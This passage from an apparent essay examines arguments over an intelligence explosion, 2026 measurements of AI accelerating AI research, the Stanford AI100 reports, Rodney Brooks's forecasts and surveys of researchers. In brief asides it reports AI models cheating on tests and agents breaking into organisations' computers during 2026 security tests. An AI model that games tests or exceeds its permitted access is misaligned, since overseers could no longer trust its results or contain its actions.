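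Walsh also objects that speed is not intelligence, since a dog is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. He quoted Pinker, who had written in 2008 that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". But the case for runaway intelligence doesn't depend on that claim about processing power. If a machine can already do a good researcher's work, running it a hundred times faster gives a century's worth of thinking in a year. More computing power also does more than increase speed, because larger networks with more training gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Walsh's point about speed still holds for work outside the machine, since a faster mind still has to wait for an experiment to finish.

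Walsh also doubted that human-level intelligence is a special threshold. Intelligence increases from cockroaches to mice to humans, and varies among humans, so it isn't clear whose level a machine would have to pass before runaway improvement began. A common answer is that humans are special because they can design intelligent machines, but Walsh replied that this assumes the point in dispute, that people are clever enough to build a machine that can start the process. He accepted that there might be a tipping point somewhere. Believers in an intelligence explosion can place it where machines do AI research as well as human researchers. Even this threshold looks too sharp, because AI began to help with research years before it could replace a researcher.

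Two of the objections concern limits. Physical laws limit every machine, and Walsh saw little reason to assume that intelligence can go far beyond ours before it meets some limit. He mentioned Dunbar's number, the estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships, which is based on a correlation between brain size and social group size in primates. But a limit would rule out an intelligence explosion only if it were low. A machine that stopped improving at a thousand times human ability would still have gone through one, and neither side can say where the limit is.

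Some problems are also too hard for any computer, however much it improves. If solving a puzzle with *n* pieces takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more pieces in the same time, because 2<sup>10</sup> is about 1,000. No computer can answer provably undecidable questions at any speed. But humans face the same barriers, so a machine could fail to solve all of these problems and still be far better than people at everything else. Walsh himself noted that the theory mostly describes worst cases, while AI usually involves finding solutions that are good enough.

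According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepted that change is accelerating and that superintelligence will come, but denied that this would be a break in history. He saw no reason to think it would matter more on a cosmic scale than earlier jumps in complexity. He may be right, but an event can be small on that scale and still be catastrophic for life on Earth, as the extinction of the dinosaurs was.

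### How fast returns diminish

Walsh's remaining objection, that returns diminish, is much harder to answer. Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 1. Its first redesign adds ½, the next adds ¼, the next ⅛, and so on. The total approaches 2 but never reaches it, no matter how many redesigns there are. Walsh concluded that a system whose gains halve each time can never more than double its intelligence.

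That conclusion also requires an assumption about the size of the first gain. If each gain is half the previous one, the total gain can't exceed twice the first, but that limit can still be high. An AI whose first redesign made it ten times as intelligent would gain 9 times its original intelligence from that redesign and 18 times in total, so it would level off at 19 times the original level.

A more general model lets returns diminish at different rates. Let *I* be a machine's intelligence and suppose that it grows according to

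d*I*/d*t* = *cI*<sup>*k*</sup>

where *c* sets the initial speed and *k* says how much extra intelligence helps with further improvement. If *k* is 1, a machine twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If *k* is ½, it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, and if *k* is 2, four times as fast. In the table, all three machines start at 1 and initially improve by 10% a year.

| *k* | Intelligence after *t* years | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Thousandfold gain takes |
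|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1 + *t*/20)<sup>2</sup> | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 612 years |
| 1 | *e*<sup>*t*/10</sup> | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 69 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − *t*/10) | 5 years | 2.5 years | just under 10 years |

Growth follows the same three patterns as in Kurzweil's model of computing. Doublings slow when *k* is below 1 and keep a steady pace when it is 1, like Walsh's 2<sup>*t*</sup>. When *k* is above 1, they speed up until the formula reaches infinity, like Walsh's 1/(1 − *t*). No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so something outside the equation, such as a shortage of chips, must limit growth before then.

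Chalmers described a case where *k* is 2. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and then AIs running on those computers take over the work. The AIs finish the next two years' work in one year, because they now run twice as fast, and the following two years' work in six months. The sum of two years, one year, six months and so on never exceeds four years.

Whether *k* is above 1 depends largely on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, *I* is the amount of research they do per day, and *I* doubles *r* times whenever the total research done so far doubles. Then *k* is 2 − 1/*r*. If *r* is ½, *k* is zero and *I* rises by the same amount every year. If *r* is 2, *k* is 1.5 and there is a runaway, even though each further 1% improvement takes more research than the one before. To refute the explosion,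 a critic therefore has to show that returns diminish fast enough to keep *r* below 1, not just that they diminish.

The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest recent case for doubting an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that an explosion would require growth to keep accelerating over several orders of magnitude. That is an extraordinary claim, and he thought its defenders had given far too little evidence for it. For example, Chalmers's comparison with Turing concerns one step between two levels of ability and doesn't show that later steps will be as large.

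One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. This is a sign of diminishing returns, but it still fits a runaway well. Research effort doubled a little over four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, which makes *r* about five. The comparison is rough, since twice as many transistors don't do twice as much research and chipmakers also need new factories. Still, chips kept improving quickly because research effort kept growing, and in an intelligence explosion AI would supply more of that effort.

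Thorstad also argued that exponentially more computing power has often brought only steady gains, for example in chess and weather forecasting. Whether gains look steady depends on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Walsh had likewise argued that the same growth in intelligence is exponential on one scale and linear on another. The value of *k* also changes with the scale, so it means little without a stated measure.

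His other main worry was bottlenecks. When one part of a process speeds up, the slow parts still limit the whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher still works only twice as fast. Experiments, chips or electricity might be the slow parts of an intelligence explosion. People can now test this objection.

### AI at work on AI research

In 2016 AI contributed almost nothing to AI research, too little for anyone to measure. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. The agents still did only a tiny share of the high-level planning, and a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

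OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reported that the agents were now completing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) highlights their uneven performance. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

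These figures show that AI does a lot of the work, but not that research is going much faster. Grendel1209 (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, thought that OpenAI's own charts suggested that it wasn't. *Grendel1209's Shortform* noted that researchers' use of AI had risen about 900% since July and the amount of code changed per person about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A bottleneck would produce this pattern, and OpenAI had said in September that computing power might become a more important one. But researchers might also have been choosing better or larger experiments, which a count of experiments wouldn't measure.

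The researcher Thomas Kwa has examined how much an increase in code output can tell us about progress. In the strictest kind of model, every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If that other work takes half of everyone's time and doesn't speed up, code output can only about double. Under this model, an eightfold rise would mean that AI had also sped up some of the other work, or that much of the extra code was worth little. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, don't accept all his assumptions.

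METR tried to measure the progress itself during eleven weeks inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, when it had access to data on unreleased models and interviewed about fifteen employees. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company has progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it.

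If that is right, it is the first good measurement of the feedback that Good described. The estimate is also quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the tests, and Lorica reports that it falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic, which could remove confidential information from the report, took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

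The result nevertheless surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) In this case, the people who expected stronger feedback than most were more accurate.

### Why doubled progress takes much more than doubled research

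In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a forecaster who works at METR but not on this assessment, tried to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Cotra reasons that models improve through better methods and more computing power for training, and that AI assistance speeds up only the improvement in methods. To double the overall pace, methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast given the uncertainty about the data.

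Finding better methods takes people's work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling the rate through work alone requires nine times as much work. That gives a range of four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

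Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is consistent with the estimate but may be weak evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and called its staff survey very weak evidence, because it had few participants and crude questions, and because METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. The square-root rule is also a convenient assumption. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast researchers could not double the pace, and the speed-up would need another explanation.

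Cotra's calculation gives Thorstad some support. If it is right, making research work roughly ten times as fast has only doubled the pace of progress. On the same assumptions, quadrupling the original pace would require researchers to work about 30 to 50 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI does help to speed up its own development, but much of the gain in research speed does not carry through to progress. A runaway would require AI to improve fast enough to make up for that loss in each cycle.

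### Can AI choose good experiments?

If experiments are the bottleneck, an AI that chooses them well is more useful than one that writes code quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding. It gave 20 AI models eight research problems, such as how to select training data for a language model. The models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote the code for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

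The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. This measure of efficiency had doubled every fourteen months until December 2025 and every three months since.

*TasteVal* found no similar acceleration in the quality of the models' final results, which doubled about every fifteen months throughout. Both trends can be true because small, steady gains in quality can look like explosive gains in efficiency. Suppose a model's score rises by one point each time the computing used doubles. A model that scores one point higher than another at every stage then needs half the computing to reach any given score, and a model that scores two points higher needs a quarter. Efficiency matters to a company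 short of chips, but quality matters more to one that wants results its rivals cannot achieve.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI compare 540 of the models' chosen solutions with the published literature. It found many new combinations of known methods and some modified methods, but no solution with a newly invented part. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either. The test gave neither the models nor the experts much time or reason to invent anything, so it is weak evidence about which of them would do so first.

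The problems were easier to automate than most real research because each came with a quick and reliable way to score a solution, and the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. When the researchers hid the scoring from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, its efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems this could have been chance. Jaffe and Sherburn still put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which raised its probability of a runaway driven by better research judgement alone from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. The result mostly shows how much such forecasts depend on one rate that nobody had measured before.

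### One speed-up or many

The pace of AI progress could double without starting a runaway. If it doubles once and stays there, ten years of progress at the old rate takes five. If it doubles again every time AI makes another two years' worth of progress at the old rate, the first year is the same, with two years' worth of progress, but the next two years' worth takes six months, and the whole series of doublings is over in less than two years.

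*AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026), which argues for a pause in AI development, suggests that companies may soon see a fourfold speed-up and then an eightfold one. That is possible, but it assumes that *k* is above 1, which one doubling can't establish. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against Thorstad's prediction that bottlenecks would appear early, but outsiders can't check METR's analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic also removed it.

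Anthropic's criterion for taking the possibility seriously is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly reached its early warning threshold. A second measurement of the same kind in late 2027 would be much more informative than the first. A pace still about twice the old one would support Walsh's view of what happens after a speed-up. If the pace has doubled again without a matching rise in computing power, that would be strong evidence that the feedback compounds.

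## The Stanford panel of 2016 and Rodney Brooks's dated forecasts

Walsh, Allen and the other critics of runaway intelligence spoke only for themselves. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University set up in 2014, came closer to giving an official view. It recruits a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, and the first panel concluded in September 2016 that AI was not an imminent threat to humanity. One of its members, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had argued much the same since 2014, and in 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions. Both the panel and Brooks wanted to correct popular forecasts, and enough time has passed to mark their own forecasts as strictly as the volunteers marked Kurzweil's.

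### Who sat on the panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed the study. As president of the main American society of AI researchers, he had convened a panel in 2008 and 2009 on the long-term future of AI. Its members disagreed about superintelligence but thought the exercise was worth repeating. Horvitz's slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), describe an endowment intended to last as long as Stanford does. His original list of topics included "loss of control of AI systems".

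The study's standing committee gave the first panel a much narrower task, which was to consider how AI might change daily life in a typical North American city by 2030. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, led the panel of 17. Most members were university AI researchers, but the panel also included a law professor, an economist, and people from Microsoft, Google's X laboratory and the AI institute that Paul Allen had founded. Nobody came from DeepMind or OpenAI, which were openly trying to build AGI, or from a group that studied existential risk. The panel drafted several parts of the report in February 2016, a month before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

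### "No cause for concern"

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) covered eight areas of city life, from transport to entertainment. Journalists paid most attention to the Stanford panel's remark that it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel's main reason was that nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future. The panel also stressed that every existing AI system could do only the task it was built for, and that each application had taken years of research and its own design.

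The organisers defended this picture a little over two years later, writing that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". People naturally assume that if AI can help to drive a car it should also be able to fold laundry, but the organisers thought the two jobs needed very different algorithms. They also said that the authors had deliberately given little weight to views they considered too optimistic or pessimistic. Such views were common in the press, but the authors wanted to give a sober assessment by people at the centre of AI's development.

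That is a sensible way to write about traffic and schools, but a bad way to assess a small chance of disaster. Suppose 18 experts put the chance at 1% and two put it at 30%. The average is 3.9%, but leaving out the two pessimists lowers it to 1%. They may well be wrong, but the panel couldn't know that without answering their arguments, and it had neither the time nor the instructions to do so.

The word "imminent" also limited the panel's claim. Neither Bostrom nor Hawking had said that a catastrophe was imminent, so the panel's sentence was compatible with nearly everything they had said, although many readers took it as a rebuttal.

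### Russell's and Tegmark's objections

Stuart Russell objected most to another of the panel's claims, that a race of superhuman robots was not "on the horizon or probably even possible". In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he wrote that he had never before seen serious AI researchers publicly claim that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

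The comparison is a little harsh, since the panel wrote "probably" and may have been thinking of film robots more than of AI in general. But Russell was right that the report contained no argument for the claim. The fact that today's systems are specialised is very weak evidence about what is possible. Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day.

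Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that superintelligence might arrive in decades, in centuries or never, and that nobody knew which. He called it a myth that anyone could rule it out for this century. He classed Brooks as a "techno-sceptic", someone who thinks superhuman AI is so hard to build that worrying about it now is silly.

One can still argue, as the panel did, that no machine has *self-sustaining* long-term goals. Today's AI agents can work on a task for hours or days, but people normally assign the task, and the agent stops when it is done. Yet the agents that broke into real organisations' computers during security tests in 2026 had no such goals. A machine doesn't need them to be dangerous, so their absence was much less reassuring than the panel supposed.

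### The projections of 2016, ten years on

The panel was forecasting for 2030, so some of its projections have four years left. Several are already clear enough to mark.

| Projection in 2016 | Position in 2026 | Mark so far |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles will soon be commonplace, and people will own fewer cars | Driverless taxis run in several American cities but carry a tiny share of passengers | too optimistic |
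| Home robots will stay limited to narrow jobs | Robots fail at most household tasks | right |
| AI will change doctors' mental work by 2030, but regulation and professional habits will slow it | AI writes many clinical notes; other uses have less evidence behind them | right |
| AI will replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term | Most jobs remain, but fewer young programmers have one | mostly right |
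| General-purpose AI is far off | One model can write software, discuss law and prove theorems | wrong |

The transport projection shows that even a cautious panel can be too optimistic. In early 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, was giving about 400,000 driverless rides a week. Americans make roughly a billion trips a day, so fewer than one trip in 10,000 was in a Waymo. The number of cars on American roads has risen since 2016.

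The panel was right to be cautious about robots in the home. It cited the cost and unreliability of mechanical parts, which better software doesn't fix. Robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks such as washing dishes and folding clothes, according to Lynch (2026) in *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of Stanford's yearly AI statistics.

The organisers' example of driving and laundry has held up less well, because the two jobs turned out to need rather similar algorithms, the opposite of what the organisers expected. In October 2024 Waymo described an experimental driving system based on Google's Gemini, a general model trained on text and images. The same week, the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry with software that also started from a model of this kind. Neither system was ready to replace what people were using.

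Lynch reports that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while employment among older developers has grown. This is roughly what we would expect if AI replaced the tasks companies used to give beginners. If so, the forecast that AI would replace "tasks rather than jobs" holds for experienced developers, but losing those tasks has also meant fewer jobs for beginners. AI may not be the only cause, because technology companies also hired unusually many people during the pandemic.

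The panel's largest error was to expect specialised systems rather than general ones that are sometimes unreliable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that current models score 60% to 90% on tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. In 2016 each of these would have been a separate project lasting years. The same volume describes such fields as still a great challenge for AI, since a tax adviser who is wrong a fifth of the time is too unreliable for most clients.

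This error matters more than the one about cars because the reassurance about existential risk depended on it. People would have plenty of time to notice a dangerous ability coming if every new ability took years of separate work, but they have much less when a single training run improves hundreds of abilities at once.

### From the second report to the third

The second panel, which included Walsh, published its report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, in September 2021. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, quoted by the news site ActuIA, thought the key change since 2016 was "a much greater concern about the potential risks and challenges of AI". These were mostly risks that people were already causing with AI, such as discrimination and disinformation. The panel also warned that AI was only a tool and should not be treated as a cure for every social problem.

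Sonenberg and Walsh (2021), who were both involved in the study, remarked that two points define a line, so a second report lets us see the direction in which AI is taking us. The line turned out to be a poor guide, since ChatGPT came out fourteen months later.

The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired a panel of 12 that again included Walsh. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Wooldridge as saying that since 2021 "powerful general purpose AI tools" have gone from speculation to everyday reality. The study's organisers had classed general-purpose AI as science fiction less than eight years earlier.

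The panel now says something similar about the dangers of AI. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve main conclusions. One is that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", while older ethical concerns need more attention than ever. Another is that in cybersecurity, powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm, as well as the people who abuse them. A third is that military AI is a transformative force in wars already under way.

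None of the twelve conclusions is a forecast of human extinction, and none gives a probability or a date for a catastrophe. Stanford's experts have given up the 2016 claim that such worries belong to films and the popular press, but they have not adopted Bostrom's view.

The panel also acknowledges that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today, and it expects the next five years to be just as surprising if the pace continues. In a talk at Stanford about the report, Wooldridge reviewed the 2021 panel's predictions. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the announcement of the talk, describes him as asking why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. Scaling means improving models by training them with more data and computing power.

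Some of the few people who expected rapid progress from more computing power, including Kurzweil, held views that the 2016 panel would have set aside as excessively optimistic. The panel had a reason to do so, because these people were often wrong about other things, but it therefore missed the most important development of the following decade.

The new panel is sceptical about scaling, which it thinks is running short of good new data and affordable computing power. Constantin reports that the panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. This may well be correct, and recent models already spend much longer reasoning before they answer. But insiders also doubted scaling in 2021, so I have little confidence in any forecast of when it will stop.

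### Brooks's argument that AI is a tool

Brooks had spent his career on machines that work in the physical world. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and then Rethink Robotics, which made factory robots. In November 2014, amid the famous warnings about AI, he published the essay *Artificial Intelligence Is a Tool, Not a Threat*. He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

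Neural networks had become very good at classifying inputs, for instance at deciding whether a picture contained a cat. Brooks blamed the worry on people mistaking this for progress towards a machine with a will of its own. He saw almost no connection between the two. Such a program has no concept of a cat, or of a world with cats in it. He thought that with spectacular luck we might have AI with the intentions of a lizard in thirty years.

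Brooks then wrote that a successfully malevolent machine would have to understand the world directly, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have dexterous hands or other tools that could out-manipulate them. He expected each of these to take thousands of scientists and engineers and, most likely, centuries.

The list is useful because we can check it. Brooks is still right about hands, but he was far too pessimistic about the technology's ability to outwit people. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues held online debates in which GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent. When GPT-4 and a human debater differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. Persuading someone in a short debate is well beyond a lizard's abilities, though it is much easier than outwitting humanity.

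The break-ins of 2026 also showed that hands are less necessary than Brooks thought. His conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because it concerns only *malevolent* AI. Searle and Pinker were also responding to a fear of malice, but Bostrom and Russell were worried about AI that was indifferent.

### Seven errors in predicting AI

In September 2017 Brooks published *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which *MIT Technology Review* reprinted in shorter form. He described seven mistakes and illustrated each:

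1. **Misjudging the time scale.** People overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The American military nearly cancelled GPS several times in the 1980s, and now runners use it to time their laps.
2. **Imagining magic.** If a technology is far enough beyond what we know, we can't tell what its limits are. Isaac Newton could not have guessed that an iPhone needs charging.
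3. **Confusing performance with competence.** A program labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park". A person who said that could also tell you whether a Frisbee is edible, but the program couldn't.
4. **Using one word for many things.** We say that a machine "learns", as we say that a child learns to use chopsticks or learns a tune, though these have little in common.
5. **Trusting exponentials.** The iPod's memory doubled about once a year until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Another ten years of that would have given 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 had 256.
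6. **Thinking like Hollywood.** In the film *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. One thing has changed and the rest of the world has stood still.
7. **Expecting quick deployment.** Brooks still saw factory computers running a version of Windows from 1990, because they worked and nobody wanted to touch them.

This is a very useful checklist for reading forecasts. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 suffered badly from the fifth and seventh errors. But a checklist can only identify bad reasoning, and a forecaster who reasons badly can still get the year right.

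Brooks's example of the third error no longer works, because a current model can describe the Frisbee photograph and also answer his questions about it. His general point still partly holds. The AI Index reports that a Google model achieved a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model on a test of reading ordinary clocks was right only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. We would assume that a person with that mathematical ability could tell the time, but we still can't assume this of a machine. Nor can we conclude from a model's mistakes about clocks that its mathematical ability isn't real.

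Brooks forecast, based on the sixth error, that superintelligence would not surprise an unprepared world, because people would first deal with annoying machines and then with somewhat nastier ones. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 fit this forecast well. Models cheated on tests and got into the wrong computers long before any of them could threaten humanity, and researchers have been able to study them. Whether such warnings come early enough depends on how quickly more dangerous machines follow, and Brooks assumed there would be plenty of time.

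### The predictions of January 2018

On 1 January 2018, Brooks made dozens of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. Their dates ran up to 1 January 2050, when he would be 95, and he meant to grade himself every year (Brooks, 2019, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*). He has published a scorecard each January since.

Brooks predicted that some things would happen *by* a certain year, and that most would happen *no earlier than* a certain year. For a few he wrote "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2050. The marks in this table follow the plain meaning of his words, but Brooks sometimes marks himself differently.

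| Prediction | Brooks's date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A private company next flies people to the edge of space | by 2018 | right, with 18 days to spare |
| A second American company launches people into orbit | by 2022 | two years late |
| The popular press runs stories that deep learning is over | by 2020 | roughly right |
| Experts agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | doubtful |
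| Driverless taxis with limited stops and hours in a major US city | not before 2021 | right |
| Driverless taxis between any two points in part of a major US city | not before 2032 | wrong by about eight years |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales | not before 2027 | right |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 to 2040 | open |
| A robot seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | not before 2048 | open |

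Brooks's third prediction, about what journalists would write, came true in January 2019, when *MIT Technology Review* suggested that the era of deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, might be coming to an end, although that suggestion was wrong.

In January 2024 Brooks judged that the "next big thing" he had forecast would follow deep learning had arrived on time, with large language models like the one behind ChatGPT. He also noted that, as he had predicted, it built on already published work, since the basic design dates from 2017. But large language models are a form of deep learning, and counting them as its successor is the kind of reading for which Rennie criticised Kurzweil. A strict marker would say that the technique Brooks expected to stall went on to produce the biggest advance of the decade.

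The taxis are the clearest miss, because passengers already have the service that Brooks thought was at least fourteen years away. Since June 2024, anyone in San Francisco has been able to hail a Waymo at any hour and ride across the city without a driver. Passengers sometimes have to walk a short way to meet the car, so a defender could say that the stops are not quite arbitrary. Brooks has a better point about the word "driverless", because the cars are not fully independent and staff in remote offices answer queries from them in unclear situations. In December 2025, a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights, and so many Waymos sent requests for help at once that some blocked the streets.

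Brooks's forecasts for driverless cars held up much better than the car industry's, and a city planner who relied on his dates would have made fewer expensive mistakes than one who believed the manufacturers. In 2018 several companies were promising large driverless fleets within two or three years. General Motors had planned to launch a taxi without a steering wheel in 2019, but gave up on driverless taxis in 2024.

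### A sceptic's dates are easier to meet

Brooks's score can't fairly be compared directly with Kurzweil's. A Kurzweil prediction that something will happen by 2019 is wrong if it happens later, whereas a Brooks prediction that it will happen no earlier than 2032 is wrong only if it happens sooner. Slow progress therefore favors Brooks's score over Kurzweil's regardless of their skill, and rapid progress does the reverse. Someone who had predicted "not before 2050" for everything would have a very good record on household robots, but those predictions wouldn't help anyone estimate when the robots will arrive.

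The predictions with both an early and a late date are the most informative, since Brooks is wrong if the event comes either too soon or too late. There are only a few, and the one on dexterous hands won't be settled for years. Brooks also grades his own predictions, as Kurzweil did in 2010, but he fixed the wording in advance, reprints it every year next to the result, and has often admitted that he was too optimistic.

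People may never agree on whether some of the most ambitious predictions came true. Brooks thought that no robot before 2050 would have "any real idea" of its own existence, or understand people as a six-year-old does. Today's language models can explain people's mistakes and motives better than most six-year-olds can. Brooks could reply that the models perform well but lack competence, and he did not specify in his forecast what test would satisfy him.

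The list also omits the areas where the largest changes happened. Brooks made predictions about taxis, parking garages, delivery robots and flying cars, but none about programs that write software or prove theorems. The 2026 Stanford panel names mathematics and software development among the fields that people believed were beyond the reach of AI. As a roboticist, Brooks naturally focused on the physical world, where he has been one of the best forecasters of the period.

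In a September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that the humanoid robots now attracting billions of dollars would not learn to use their hands by watching videos of people. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and video captures none of the information they provide. In January 2026 he added new predictions for the next ten years, including that robots in actual use would still be far less dexterous than human hands in 2036. This prediction is easier to check than the one about six-year-olds, because anyone can test a robot's dexterity with a simple task such as sewing on a shirt button.

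## What surveys of AI researchers found

Brooks and the Stanford panel gave only their own views, and people on both sides of the argument claimed that most AI researchers agreed with them. Since 2012, several teams have tested such claims by asking researchers, sometimes thousands of them, when machines will match people and how bad the consequences could be. The answers show how far Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and the warnings of catastrophe departed from expert opinion, but they don't bear on the forecasts about ageing.

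Researchers disagreed about the danger long before Bostrom wrote about it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) cites a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists by the British AI pioneer Donald Michie. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it negligible, but most of the others called it substantial. At the 2006 anniversary conference, 41% of 123 voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

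### The poll for Bostrom's book

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They polled attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living AI researchers. Of the 549, 170 (31%) replied. The median answers were 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

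The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and people who attend such conferences tend to think AGI is worth working on. This affected the estimates of danger more than the dates. The median date among the most-cited researchers was 2050. On average, the AGI group gave a 24% chance that the long-run outcome would be "extremely bad", which the poll equated with existential catastrophe, while the most-cited researchers gave 8%. The headline figure of a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome falls to 21% among the most-cited researchers.

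The invitation also said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, which includes the word "dangers". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". To find out whether other sceptics had also declined, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three then answered, which was too few to tell.

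Respondents also chose which kinds of research they thought would contribute most to human-level AI. None of the 29 most-cited researchers who replied chose copying a whole brain, compared with 46% of the AGI group. Kurzweil's views differed from those of leading researchers much more on how human-level AI would be reached than on when.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, who ran Paul Allen's AI institute and sat on the 2016 Stanford panel, thought Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers, sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for distinguished work. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty replied (41%). None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose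 ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

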